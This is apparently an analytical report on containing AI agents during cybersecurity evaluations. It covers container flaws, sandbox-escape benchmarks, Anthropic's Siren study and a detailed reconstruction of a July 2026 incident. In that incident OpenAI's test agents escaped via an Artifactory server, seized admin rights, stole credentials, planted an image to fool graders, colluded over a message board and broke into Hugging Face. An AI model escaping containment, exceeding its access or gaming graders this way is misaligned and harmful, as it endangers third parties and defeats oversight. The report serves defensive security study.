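| Terrarium, CVE-2026-5752 | Permission to submit code | Yes | No fix |
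| Agenta, CVE-2026-27952 | Permission to supply scoring code | Yes | 0.48.1 |
| Vercel Sandbox | An approved server that checks certificates in a certain way | Depends on the approved hosts | No fix when reported |

Attackers could exploit 11 of these 17 flaws under default settings. Only the three runc flaws of November 2025 clearly needed an unusual configuration, and the other three are unclear or depend on the setup. The share among all container flaws is probably lower, because flaws that work by default attract more attention and are more likely to be on a list like this one.

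Several useful protections are off by default, so standard settings should give an evaluator little reassurance. User namespaces would have blocked CVE-2019-5736 and two of the three flaws from November 2025. For the third, CVE-2025-52881, Sarai recommends running runc itself without root privileges.

Control over images matters even more, because seven of the 17 flaws required a malicious image or build file. An evaluator who builds every image from inspected sources and prevents agents from changing the images, including those in the registry, removes most of that risk even before patching. Network rules would have kept an agent from reaching ingress-nginx and Ray.

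None of these measures would have stopped Copy Fail, because the agent needed no special image, extra privileges or connection to another service. The remaining options were to give each sandbox its own kernel, block the vulnerable feature or update quickly. An evaluator who relied on updates could still have been exposed after 29 April, because some distributions had no new kernel to install for several days.

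## Controlled tests of agents against containers and known flaws

A vulnerability record describes what an attacker could do with a flaw, but not whether a language model could exploit it or would try. Two public benchmarks from the first half of 2026 give some evidence of models' ability, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published a few measurements of their inclination.

### SandboxEscapeBench

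In March 2026, AISI announced SandboxEscapeBench, which it built with a researcher at the University of Oxford. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put the container under test inside a virtual machine and hid a short secret text, the flag, among the virtual machine's own files. An agent that reads the flag has escaped the container but is still inside a virtual machine with no known weaknesses, so the researchers can let it succeed without risking their own systems.

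The agent gets a command line, usually with root access inside the container, and a network connection. The prompt includes an instruction to escape the container but doesn't identify the weakness. Nobody monitors for intrusions, so the agent doesn't need to avoid detection.

Each of the 18 tasks contains a weakness that the researchers planted and know how to exploit. Some of these weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as a container with far too many privileges. Others are published flaws in old software, including the runc flaws of 2019 and 2024. A specialist rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long an experienced professional would need, and two other specialists largely agreed with the ratings. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 should take less than half an hour, and those at level 5 should take one to two hours.

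| Layer | Tasks | Levels 1–2 | Level 3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Runtime | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Kernel | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| All | 18 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

In the first round, nine models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did best and succeeded in about half of all attempts. They solved the easy tasks reliably and succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3. No model solved any task at levels 4 or 5. The smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of all attempts.

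Three of the four orchestration tasks and two of the six kernel tasks therefore went unsolved in that round, whereas all eight runtime tasks were at level 3 or below. These results don't show that orchestrators are safe, since the fourth orchestration task, an account with excessive rights on the cluster, would take a professional about ten minutes.

Many attempts cost only about $1. Each doubling of the token budget raised success by roughly the same amount. An evaluator who runs thousands of agents has in effect already paid for many attempts.

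The hardest tasks went unsolved for about two months. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and it solved every task in at least one of five attempts. The researchers gave the newer models 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the earlier limit, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Mythos Preview failed 14 times. If it made the planned 90 attempts, it succeeded in about 84% of them. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 failed 30 to 32 times each, about a third of the time.

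In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the agent had crashed it early on while trying an attack. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would end the attempt and attract attention. That assumption may be optimistic for a busy evaluation cluster, where containers often crash for ordinary reasons and an automatic restart might be the only response.

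### Known flaws and unplanned exits

All of these scores measure how well agents exploit known weaknesses. Most of the planted weaknesses have had public write-ups for years, and the models' training data probably includes them. According to AISI, every successful breakout in the first round used an already disclosed flaw.

The researchers tested how much of the difficulty lay in recognising the weakness. When they told Opus 4.5 what the weakness was, the model's success on hard tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 improved at small token budgets but hardly at all at larger ones. Recognising a documented flaw is much easier than discovering a new one in current software, so a perfect score on this benchmark doesn't mean an agent could escape a fully patched, well-configured container.

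Perhaps the most useful result for evaluators came during the benchmark's development, when agents found four ways out that the researchers had not intended. Two relied on default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine, and two used a known kernel flaw that was easier to exploit than the planted one. If specialists building a test of escape left these exits open, a team that sets up a cluster in a hurry to test something else will probably leave more.

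### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a much larger test, with 898 tasks that are each built on a real vulnerability: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Google's engine for running JavaScript in a browser) and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn these into an attack that runs code without permission, and prove that the attack worked by fetching a flag.

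In the main experiment, each model had one two-hour attempt per task. The developers' safeguards against misuse were off, and so were standard defences such as placing a program at a random location in memory. The researchers then repeated the solved tasks with those defences on.

| Model (May 2026) | Flags captured | Successes using the given flaw | Still successful with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
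| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |

An AI judge decided whether each attack had used the given flaw. A Claude model was the only judge of Mythos Preview's attacks. In a check against human reviewers, it wrongly passed two of 28 attacks that used a different flaw. At that rate, the true figure would be about 152 instead of 157, a minor difference.

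The difference between the first two columns matters more. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 without relying on the flaw they were given. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby. Less often, it decided the given flaw was unusable and looked for others. Some of these flaws may already have been public, since the software was old. Even so, this is some evidence that agents can discover flaws, which the benchmark wasn't designed to measure.

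ExploitGym's kernel tasks are the closest to a container escape, because the agent starts inside a restricted process and has to take over the kernel beneath it. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 tasks (11%), Mythos Preview solved 12 (6%), and no other model solved more than one. Mythos Preview solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench, but there it had five attempts and a huge token budget, and every task had a known solution. Many of ExploitGym's kernel flaws come from automated bug reports, and nobody has shown that all of them are exploitable.

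GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, or roughly $260 per success. That is small compared with the cost of a security researcher's time.

### Why 157 solved and 198 unsolved are not comparable

By August 2026, OpenAI had reported that 198 of the 898 tasks remained unsolved by any model after many attempts in its internal tests. At least one model must therefore have solved each of the other 700 (78%). Mythos Preview had solved 157 (17%) three months earlier, so this looks like rapid progress.

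Some of the difference may be progress, since OpenAI was testing newer models. But 157 is the number of tasks one model solved with one attempt at each, while 700 is the number that any model solved in any attempt. Repetition alone makes a big difference, because small chances of success add up over many attempts. Wang and colleagues saw a small version of this effect when they combined the successes of all their models and added some six-hour runs, which raised the total from 157 to 239.

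OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. OpenAI counts correct answers, which may include flags that an agent captured through another flaw. On that looser count, Mythos Preview would score 226. The July incident, in which agents searched online for solutions, also happened in ExploitGym, so a few of the correct answers may not reflect any skill at exploitation.

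The 198 are not a reliable limit on what models can do either. Not every task in the benchmark has a reference solution, so some may be impossible.

The OpenAI figure is nearly useless for comparing two models, but it is arguably the more relevant of the two figures to an evaluator's risk, because a sandbox has to withstand every attempt by every model.

### Later results

Mythos Preview solved every task in the public version of SandboxEscapeBench at least once. AISI keeps a private set of tasks for its own use.

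Models are further from the maximum score on other benchmarks. ExploitBench covers 41 real vulnerabilities and measures how close a model gets to full control in three trials. When Claude Mythos 5 was released, between April and August 2026, The Decoder reported that it scored 78%, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview and 40% for Claude Opus 4.8. In earlier ExploitBench tests, Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to the benchmark's developers, who checked the results.

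Finding flaws and exploiting them are somewhat separate skills. Anthropic said Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but was still substantially behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported on 10 November that Mythos 5.2 had found 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, against 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Those flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data. A security firm that Anthropic doesn't name provided better evidence of discovery, reporting that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

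### Whether agents try

An agent that can break out of its sandbox may never try to. SandboxEscapeBench and ExploitGym instruct the agent to attack, so they reveal little about how often it would do so unprompted. An agent's ability to attack can also improve while its unprompted attempts become less frequent. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports better bug hunting and fewer sandbox escapes in the same model.

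A model's reluctance can also distort a test of its ability. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of its attempts on SandboxEscapeBench, against 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent. Reluctance may also explain part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 initially refused four of the 18 tasks and gave up early in 92% of its failures. Opus 4.5 never gave up before it ran out of tokens. An evaluator shouldn't treat GPT-5.2's low score as a safety margin, since a different prompt might remove the reluctance.

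After the July incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with a production system prompt and its usual surrounding software, instead of the light, generic prompts OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup for Codex, its coding product, in another.

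The compromise rate after a 100-fold drop depends on the starting rate. If agents had compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs, the drop would leave 0.2%, which still gives an 86% chance of at least one compromise over a thousand independent runs. The word "could" also suggests that the 100-fold figure is a favourable case, not an average.

OpenAI's investigation also found that agents were more likely to probe the sandbox when they worked for longer. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the benchmark but accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board. Agents seem to turn to illegitimate approaches when they run out of legitimate ones. Training had encouraged this behaviour. When an intended tool was missing or broken, agents sometimes earned a reward for getting around the problem through the infrastructure, and such probing became more common over one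 of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

This is a problem for evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do. They tend to choose very hard tasks and large token budgets, which seem to make the model both more likely to attack the environment and more able to do so.

### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Anthropic's Siren test covers cases in which nobody asks the agent to attack anything. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (24 November 2026), O'Rahilly and Kaviani gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help complete the task. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did.

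Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting, so those rates are not estimates for ordinary evaluations. They do show that an agent can cross a boundary without hostile instructions. Containment fails when the agent reaches outside the boundary, even if it behaves well afterward. If the agent finds the answer there, that may also make its score invalid.

According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures may well come from Siren. If so, the 3.1% probably measures misuse after the model has reached outside, since Siren's rates for reaching outside are much higher. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to be meaningful, but the drop from Mythos 5's 39% is large.

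Mythos 5 had also misbehaved in a test that wasn't about sandbox escape. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise (21%), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. The 21% and the 39% measure different things, but both suggest that a high rate in a weakened sandbox can be a real warning.

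Instructions and tools made a big difference in Siren too. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses. The best result was a 96% reduction in how often models reached outside the sandbox, which would lower a starting rate of 30% to about 1%. Explaining the rules takes little effort and probably doesn't reduce measured ability much, although a prompt full of warnings might make an agent hold back on the task itself.

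### Models that suspect a test

Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was in a test than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The 3.1% misuse rate may therefore be too low. In a bad case, if the model suspected a test in 90% of scenarios and always behaved well in those, its misuse rate in the rest would be 31%. Nothing published shows that this happened, but the 3.1% figure alone can't rule it out.

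Test awareness poses a slightly different problem for evaluators than for ordinary customers, because an evaluation really is a test. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would be fairly safe to evaluate. But a model may distinguish tests of its conduct, where it scores well by staying in the sandbox, from tests of its skill, where it scores well by capturing the flag. OpenAI's agents in July were working on a test of skill, and their efforts to trick the automated graders show that they were aware of being scored.

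Awareness of being tested matters less for SandboxEscapeBench, which openly presents the task as a game. The worry there is instead that a model might deliberately do badly to hide what it can do. The transcripts of Opus 4.5's failures show no sign of this; the model kept trying until it ran out of tokens.

### Planted flaws and the chance of an escape

None of these tests gives the probability that an agent will escape from a particular cluster. For a single run, that probability is roughly:

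P(escape) = P(a weakness is within reach) × P(the agent tries, given the weakness) × P(it succeeds, given that it tries)

SandboxEscapeBench and ExploitGym cover the last factor, and Siren mostly covers the second. None of them covers the first, because the researchers put a weakness in every task, which sets that factor to 1. The vulnerability records suggest that the first factor is far from zero for many clusters, but they don't show its value for any particular cluster.

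Multiplying published figures together would be a mistake because they come from different models, prompts and token budgets. The first factor also depends partly on the agent. As the four unplanned exits from SandboxEscapeBench show, a persistent agent finds weaknesses that a less persistent one would miss.

### No benchmark for package servers or CI systems

Wang and colleagues compare ExploitGym with 11 other cybersecurity benchmarks for agents and sort all 12 into hacking exercises, ordinary programs, browsers and kernels. None of the benchmarks is specifically about artifact repositories, container registries or CI systems. The closest is probably CVE-Bench, a set of 40 flaws in real web applications, because a package server is also a web application. In its published results, from 2025, agents succeeded in 13% of attempts at known flaws, but those results are too old to be much evidence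 about the models of late 2026.

SandboxEscapeBench covers three layers of the container stack but deliberately omits the application layer, which includes package servers, because flaws there depend on which applications an organisation runs. This choice is reasonable for a test of containers, but it excludes the service that an agent is most likely to be able to contact.

The closest test in recent system cards measures inclination. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the Mythos 5.2 card, lists a section on the model's propensity to publish harmful content to public package registries. An agent could do that with an ordinary account, so the test provides little evidence about whether the agent could break into a registry.

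Companies or governments may have private benchmarks that test agents against package servers. A public one would not be hard to design. Researchers could put an old version of a package server beside the container, inside the same kind of outer virtual machine, and check whether an agent with an ordinary login could use the server to reach a forbidden address. The flaws that JFrog fixed in 2026 would provide many realistic tasks. For now, the July 2026 incident is the main public evidence of how agents perform against a package server.

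## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their evaluation environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym and got out through OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against misuse to measure the agents' full ability.

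*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### From the first misuse to detection

The dates in this table are OpenAI's.

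| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent without internet access tries to reach outside files through Artifactory and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory for the first time |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run become administrators of Artifactory |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports network scanning. Staff trace it to the evaluation and advise that the run can continue |
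| 4 July | Heavy traffic from agents causes an Artifactory outage |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI discovers the takeover and replaces the server with a rebuilt one |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents take over an OpenAI research cluster. An alert leads OpenAI to stop ExploitGym |
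| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and says so publicly |

The July escape was therefore the second, as agents had first got out six weeks earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that an internal team noticed disallowed internet access in late May and also saw an agent using Artifactory to exchange messages with other agents. On-call staff found much the same thing on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the outage in July did not understand what the messages meant.

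According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The rebuilt server went online early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 47 hours later.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a monitoring system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company did not know whose agents had attacked it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

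The final alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, but OpenAI did not begin shutting down the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents stole credentials for OpenAI's CI system and took control of a machine in its cluster.

### The artifact repository

OpenAI relied on Artifactory to supply packages to containers that had no internet access. The agents exploited three main kinds of flaw in the server. Request forgery gave them internet access. A faulty check of login tokens let them act as administrators. Unsafe deserialization let them run code on the server and steal the key it used to sign logins. OpenAI describes the flaws as previously unknown, although Artifactory's older advisories already included flaws of the second and third kinds.

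With administrator access, the agents created their own accounts and installed plugins that ran their commands. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

On 9 July an agent took over the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. An evaluator who had tested only those controls would have concluded that the environment was sealed.

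JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That was a fast repair if JFrog is counting from the outage, but "fully patched" can only mean patched against known flaws. OpenAI had put the repaired server back in the same position, between the agents and the internet, and the agents got out again through a different flaw.

OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or products. It also does not describe any agents tampering with the packages that other runs installed, though administrators of the server could presumably have done so.

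### The image cache

The Artifactory server also cached container images, and OpenAI trusted it to return the right image for a given name. From 9 July, agents working on an evaluation exploited a flaw in this cache and stored their own image in it under the name of a trusted benchmark image.

The trusted image was for a target, the container that an agent has to attack in an ExploitGym task. If the target had started from the agents' image, the agents could have run any command on it and captured the flag. The evaluator would have recorded a successful exploit even though the agent had attacked a program of its own choosing.

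OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the altered image. Wijk and colleagues also never saw the server deliver a modified target, although their data mostly ended on 13 July. This looks more like luck than containment. OpenAI says that its infrastructure could have fetched and run the image automatically if it had created or restarted a matching container, and it mentions no safeguard that would have prevented this. (Requesting the image by digest would have provided one.)

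CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-66384, to its KEV catalogue on 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its account of the agents' attack. CISA may have based the entry on that account. If so, the agents' break-in led to a KEV entry seven weeks after it happened.

### The orchestrators

OpenAI relied on Kubernetes to isolate containers and protect the cluster's secrets. On 19 July, agents broke out of an Artifactory container by exploiting a Linux kernel flaw. The flaw was recent, but exploit code for it was already public, and the agents adapted that code to the machine they were on.

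Agents also gained full administrator rights over the cluster that day. They used these rights to start a privileged container with access to its host's files, and then to create load balancers that may have exposed a small part of the internal research infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster. It says none of this contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, most of which had ended six days earlier.

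Hugging Face's own Kubernetes clusters were harder to protect because its dataset service opens files that strangers upload. The company relied on containers to limit what those files could do. Two previously unknown flaws in the dataset software let agents read secrets and run commands on 41 production workers. After that, weak cluster permissions mattered more than flaws in code. One worker's account could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters, which listed about 54 clusters.

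In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one container to having administrative or host-level access in several clusters. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a machine's credentials, but they did not allow it to list the rest of the cluster or read the cluster's secrets. According to the Hugging Face summary reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and the related benchmark CyberGym. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

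### The CI systems

Neither company reports a flaw in a CI product. At OpenAI, agents read the CI system's tokens from files on a machine they had already taken over. OpenAI's timeline groups this theft with the agents' reading of 956 secrets from a cloud service that stores passwords and keys. Those secrets included credentials for the security tool that was monitoring the agents. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 956 secrets the agents used.

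Hugging Face's CI system ran code for the agents. The agents used a stolen key to edit a private repository and proposed the edit as a draft change, which was enough to start a CI job. The job ran code that contacted an outside address. OWASP lists this kind of attack as poisoned pipeline execution, and here an agent was the malicious contributor. The draft was closed before anyone merged it, and the change never reached a release or a live server. Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and declared them clean on 16 July, while parts of its investigation were still under way.

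### What the shared login did and did not do

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that agents with the shared Artifactory login could, without exploiting any flaw, read what others had written. The agents also started from this login on 26 June, when they turned ordinary access into administrator access.

Separate logins might not have prevented either problem. The flaw of 26 June let an ordinary user gain administrator rights, so an agent with its own ordinary login could probably have exploited it too. Wijk and colleagues say that Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another.

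The events after 6 July are better evidence. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new research runs by then, but on 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, this time without logging in. JFrog concludes that agents will find and use even a leftover upload credential. That fits what happened in May and June, but in July the agents needed only a server that accepted anonymous requests and kept some trace of them.

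The clearer problem with the shared login was that staff couldn't tell which run had done what. With one login per run, they could have seen which run had created an administrator account and revoked its access without cutting off the other runs. Staff did trace the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation on 27 June, so better records alone might not have changed the decision to let it continue.

### Tasks with no known solution

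The incident began with tasks that the agents could not do. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and attacked Artifactory, one of the few services it could reach.

ExploitGym supplied many more such tasks. The 198 of its 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved made up 93% of those the agents discussed. If that figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

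(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the misbehaviour, because agents with hard tasks also worked for longer and so had more time to find the messages. But the agents' reasoning in the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read supports that explanation, since many agents had concluded that their task was impossible before they looked for a way to cheat.

More than 198 tasks may be impossible. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. If so, OpenAI's models must have answered at least 70 to 160 of the "solved" tasks in some other way, such as by exploiting a different flaw or cheating.

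The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. Hugging Face had inferred from its logs that they came to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the flags within hours of making contact with each other. The agents had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw.

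OpenAI's version of the grader didn't make this check. The agents could have submitted the flags on the first day and received full marks, so the intrusion gained them nothing. An evaluator can't assume that an agent will stop attacking once it has the answer.

### Critical shift or ordinary failure

OpenAI calls the agents' hacking ability "a critical shift in the security landscape". It says the incident was the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction. JFrog, whose product had the flaws, agrees that AI has changed the threat.

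Horatau, a security engineer, sees the incident as a failure of design and operations that most mid-sized companies would recognize. OpenAI put hostile code in an environment that nobody had built for it, and gave every agent access to one shared server with an internet connection. He argues that almost everything OpenAI presents as a capability of the model came from the model and its surroundings together. WeLiveSecurity, a blog run by the security company ESET, likewise blames the people who failed to control the agents.

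The weaknesses themselves give some support to both sides.

| Weakness | Whose system | Could the owner have known beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Artifactory's code | OpenAI | Not the specific flaws |
| Flaws in dataset processing | Hugging Face | Not the specific flaws |
| Kernel flaw | OpenAI | Yes, it was public |
| One server that all agents could write to | OpenAI | Yes |
| Login shared by many runs | OpenAI | Yes |
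| Accounts with access to too many secrets | Hugging Face | Yes |
| Passwords and tokens on public websites | Users of Hugging Face and another service | Yes |
| An application that required no login | A customer of the cloud company Modal | Yes |

An ordinary security review could have found the problems in six of the eight rows, so OpenAI's claim that the agents defeated "hardened production environments" is hard to accept as it stands. OpenAI also concedes in its report that basics such as isolation and limited privileges matter as much as ever against such agents.

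Horatau overstates his case when he says that OpenAI's cleanup after the first compromise left behind what agents needed to repeat it. On 19 July a different internal model did find a copy of Artifactory's signing key in a part of the cache that anyone could read, and used it to become an administrator again. But OpenAI dates the theft of that key to 13 July, a week after the cleanup. More likely, OpenAI had not yet noticed the second compromise and so had not cleaned up after it.

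The first two rows of the table are the strongest evidence for OpenAI's side. Agents found unknown flaws in a widely used commercial product and in another company's software without being told to look in either. Willison (2026) notes that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with eight CVEs, though OpenAI's staff may have found some of those during the investigation. When OpenAI closed one way out, the agents found another within two days.

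Schneier asks, as a question of legal liability, how the incident differs from the Morris Worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. An important technical difference is that the worm could use only the methods its author had written into it.

### Speed, noise and cost

Accounts of the attack's speed vary widely. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) repeats a Bloomberg report that the attack took hours, where a human would have needed weeks. WeLiveSecurity says OpenAI's own presentation at the Black Hat security conference dispelled the idea that the attack was very fast. Each account fits part of the timeline. The agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in half a day, but that was nine weeks after the first attempt on Artifactory.

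Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from a four-and-a-half-day period, or roughly one every 22 seconds. A simple script can work faster, but unlike the attacker, it does not choose a new approach when the last one fails. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, and that Hugging Face saw a "step increase" in how many paths an attacker can test and how fast it can replace the failed ones.

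The agents were also noisy, and security researchers quoted in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* considered their techniques old and within the reach of any capable human team. The noise offers limited reassurance, because OpenAI failed to act on it for weeks. SANS, a security training organisation, also points out that the model was noisy because nobody had told it to be stealthy, and that an attacker could instruct a model to stay quiet.

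JFrog says the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, but doesn't say what period this covers or how much of the computing went into the attack itself. That would be about 21,000 GPUs running constantly for the six days from 8 to 13 July, or about 1,700 running constantly from 8 May to 19 July. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU hour, the total would cost $6 million.

Few criminals could spend that much on one attack, and even fewer would start with a login to the victim's package server. The escape from OpenAI's sandbox is therefore weak evidence of what outside attackers can do now. The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence for OpenAI's claim, because the agents started outside Hugging Face's systems, with tokens that anyone could have found.

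The cost is no comfort to an evaluator, though, who pays for the computing anyway and supplies the login too.

Horatau is right about what would have prevented the incident, but wrong to conclude that it is not an AI story. An ordinary program in OpenAI's environment would have reported a missing file and stopped, and the bad design would have done no harm that day. In a better environment, where the package server could contact only a few approved addresses and kept nothing between runs, the same agents would probably still have found flaws in Artifactory, but they would have had much less to gain from them.

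In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, calls a focus on securing test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The incident supports her point about motives, which persisted after the server was rebuilt. It is weaker evidence that sandboxes must fail, because OpenAI had not yet tried a good one.

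### How far one case can be trusted

Most of the public record comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face and JFrog, all of which have reputations to protect. Emphasizing how clever the agents were makes a security failure look more forgivable, whether it was in the design, the response or the product.

The Hugging Face part of the incident is the best supported. OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately at first, and on 20 July they found that their evidence included the same stolen credentials and the same outside storage account. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 files that the agents left in public repositories, so a company outside the incident could examine some of the evidence.

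The events inside OpenAI are harder to check. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions.

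The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read them. They did not catch the model lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had. They also did not check OpenAI's technical report, which they had not seen before publication.

No independent investigator has published a check of what happened on 19 July, when agents took over the cluster and the CI credentials. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, which adds some assurance, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. The evidence that nobody ran the substituted image is mainly OpenAI's word and logs from systems that agents had controlled.

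Even a perfect record of the incident would not be enough to calculate the chance of an escape per run. Wijk and colleagues count about 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and 700 that joined the attack, out of "tens of thousands" that OpenAI launched. Those 700 would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents or 0.8% of 90,000. Neither percentage would be the chance of an escape per run, because most of the 700 joined an attack that others had already begun.

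Agents escaped through Artifactory in May and again in July, using different flaws, and on 19 July a third model regained control of the server. This is enough to reject the assumption that a package server is a safe substitute for an internet connection. The incident doesn't establish whether another product would have been more secure, or how often similar escapes happen at companies that have not noticed or disclosed them.

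Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report only that OpenAI instructed the agents to use the intended flaw and warned them that they would fail if they used another. OpenAI's later experiments suggest that the prompt and the software around a model can change the rate of such attacks more than a hundredfold. Without the exact prompt, other developers can't tell how closely their own evaluations resemble the one that went wrong.

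## Evaluation incidents that needed no software flaw

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for agents that had reached the internet. Within weeks, several evaluators had reported incidents. In these cases an internet connection was already open, usually by mistake and once on purpose, so the agents didn't have to break out of anything.

### Three incidents in Irregular's test environment

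According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a search of 141,006 runs began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, which involved six runs. All six used an environment from Irregular, which runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a machine to get the flag. Anthropic's prompt stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The machines did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew.

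Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500. This isn't a rate of misbehaviour, because Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs that had a working connection.

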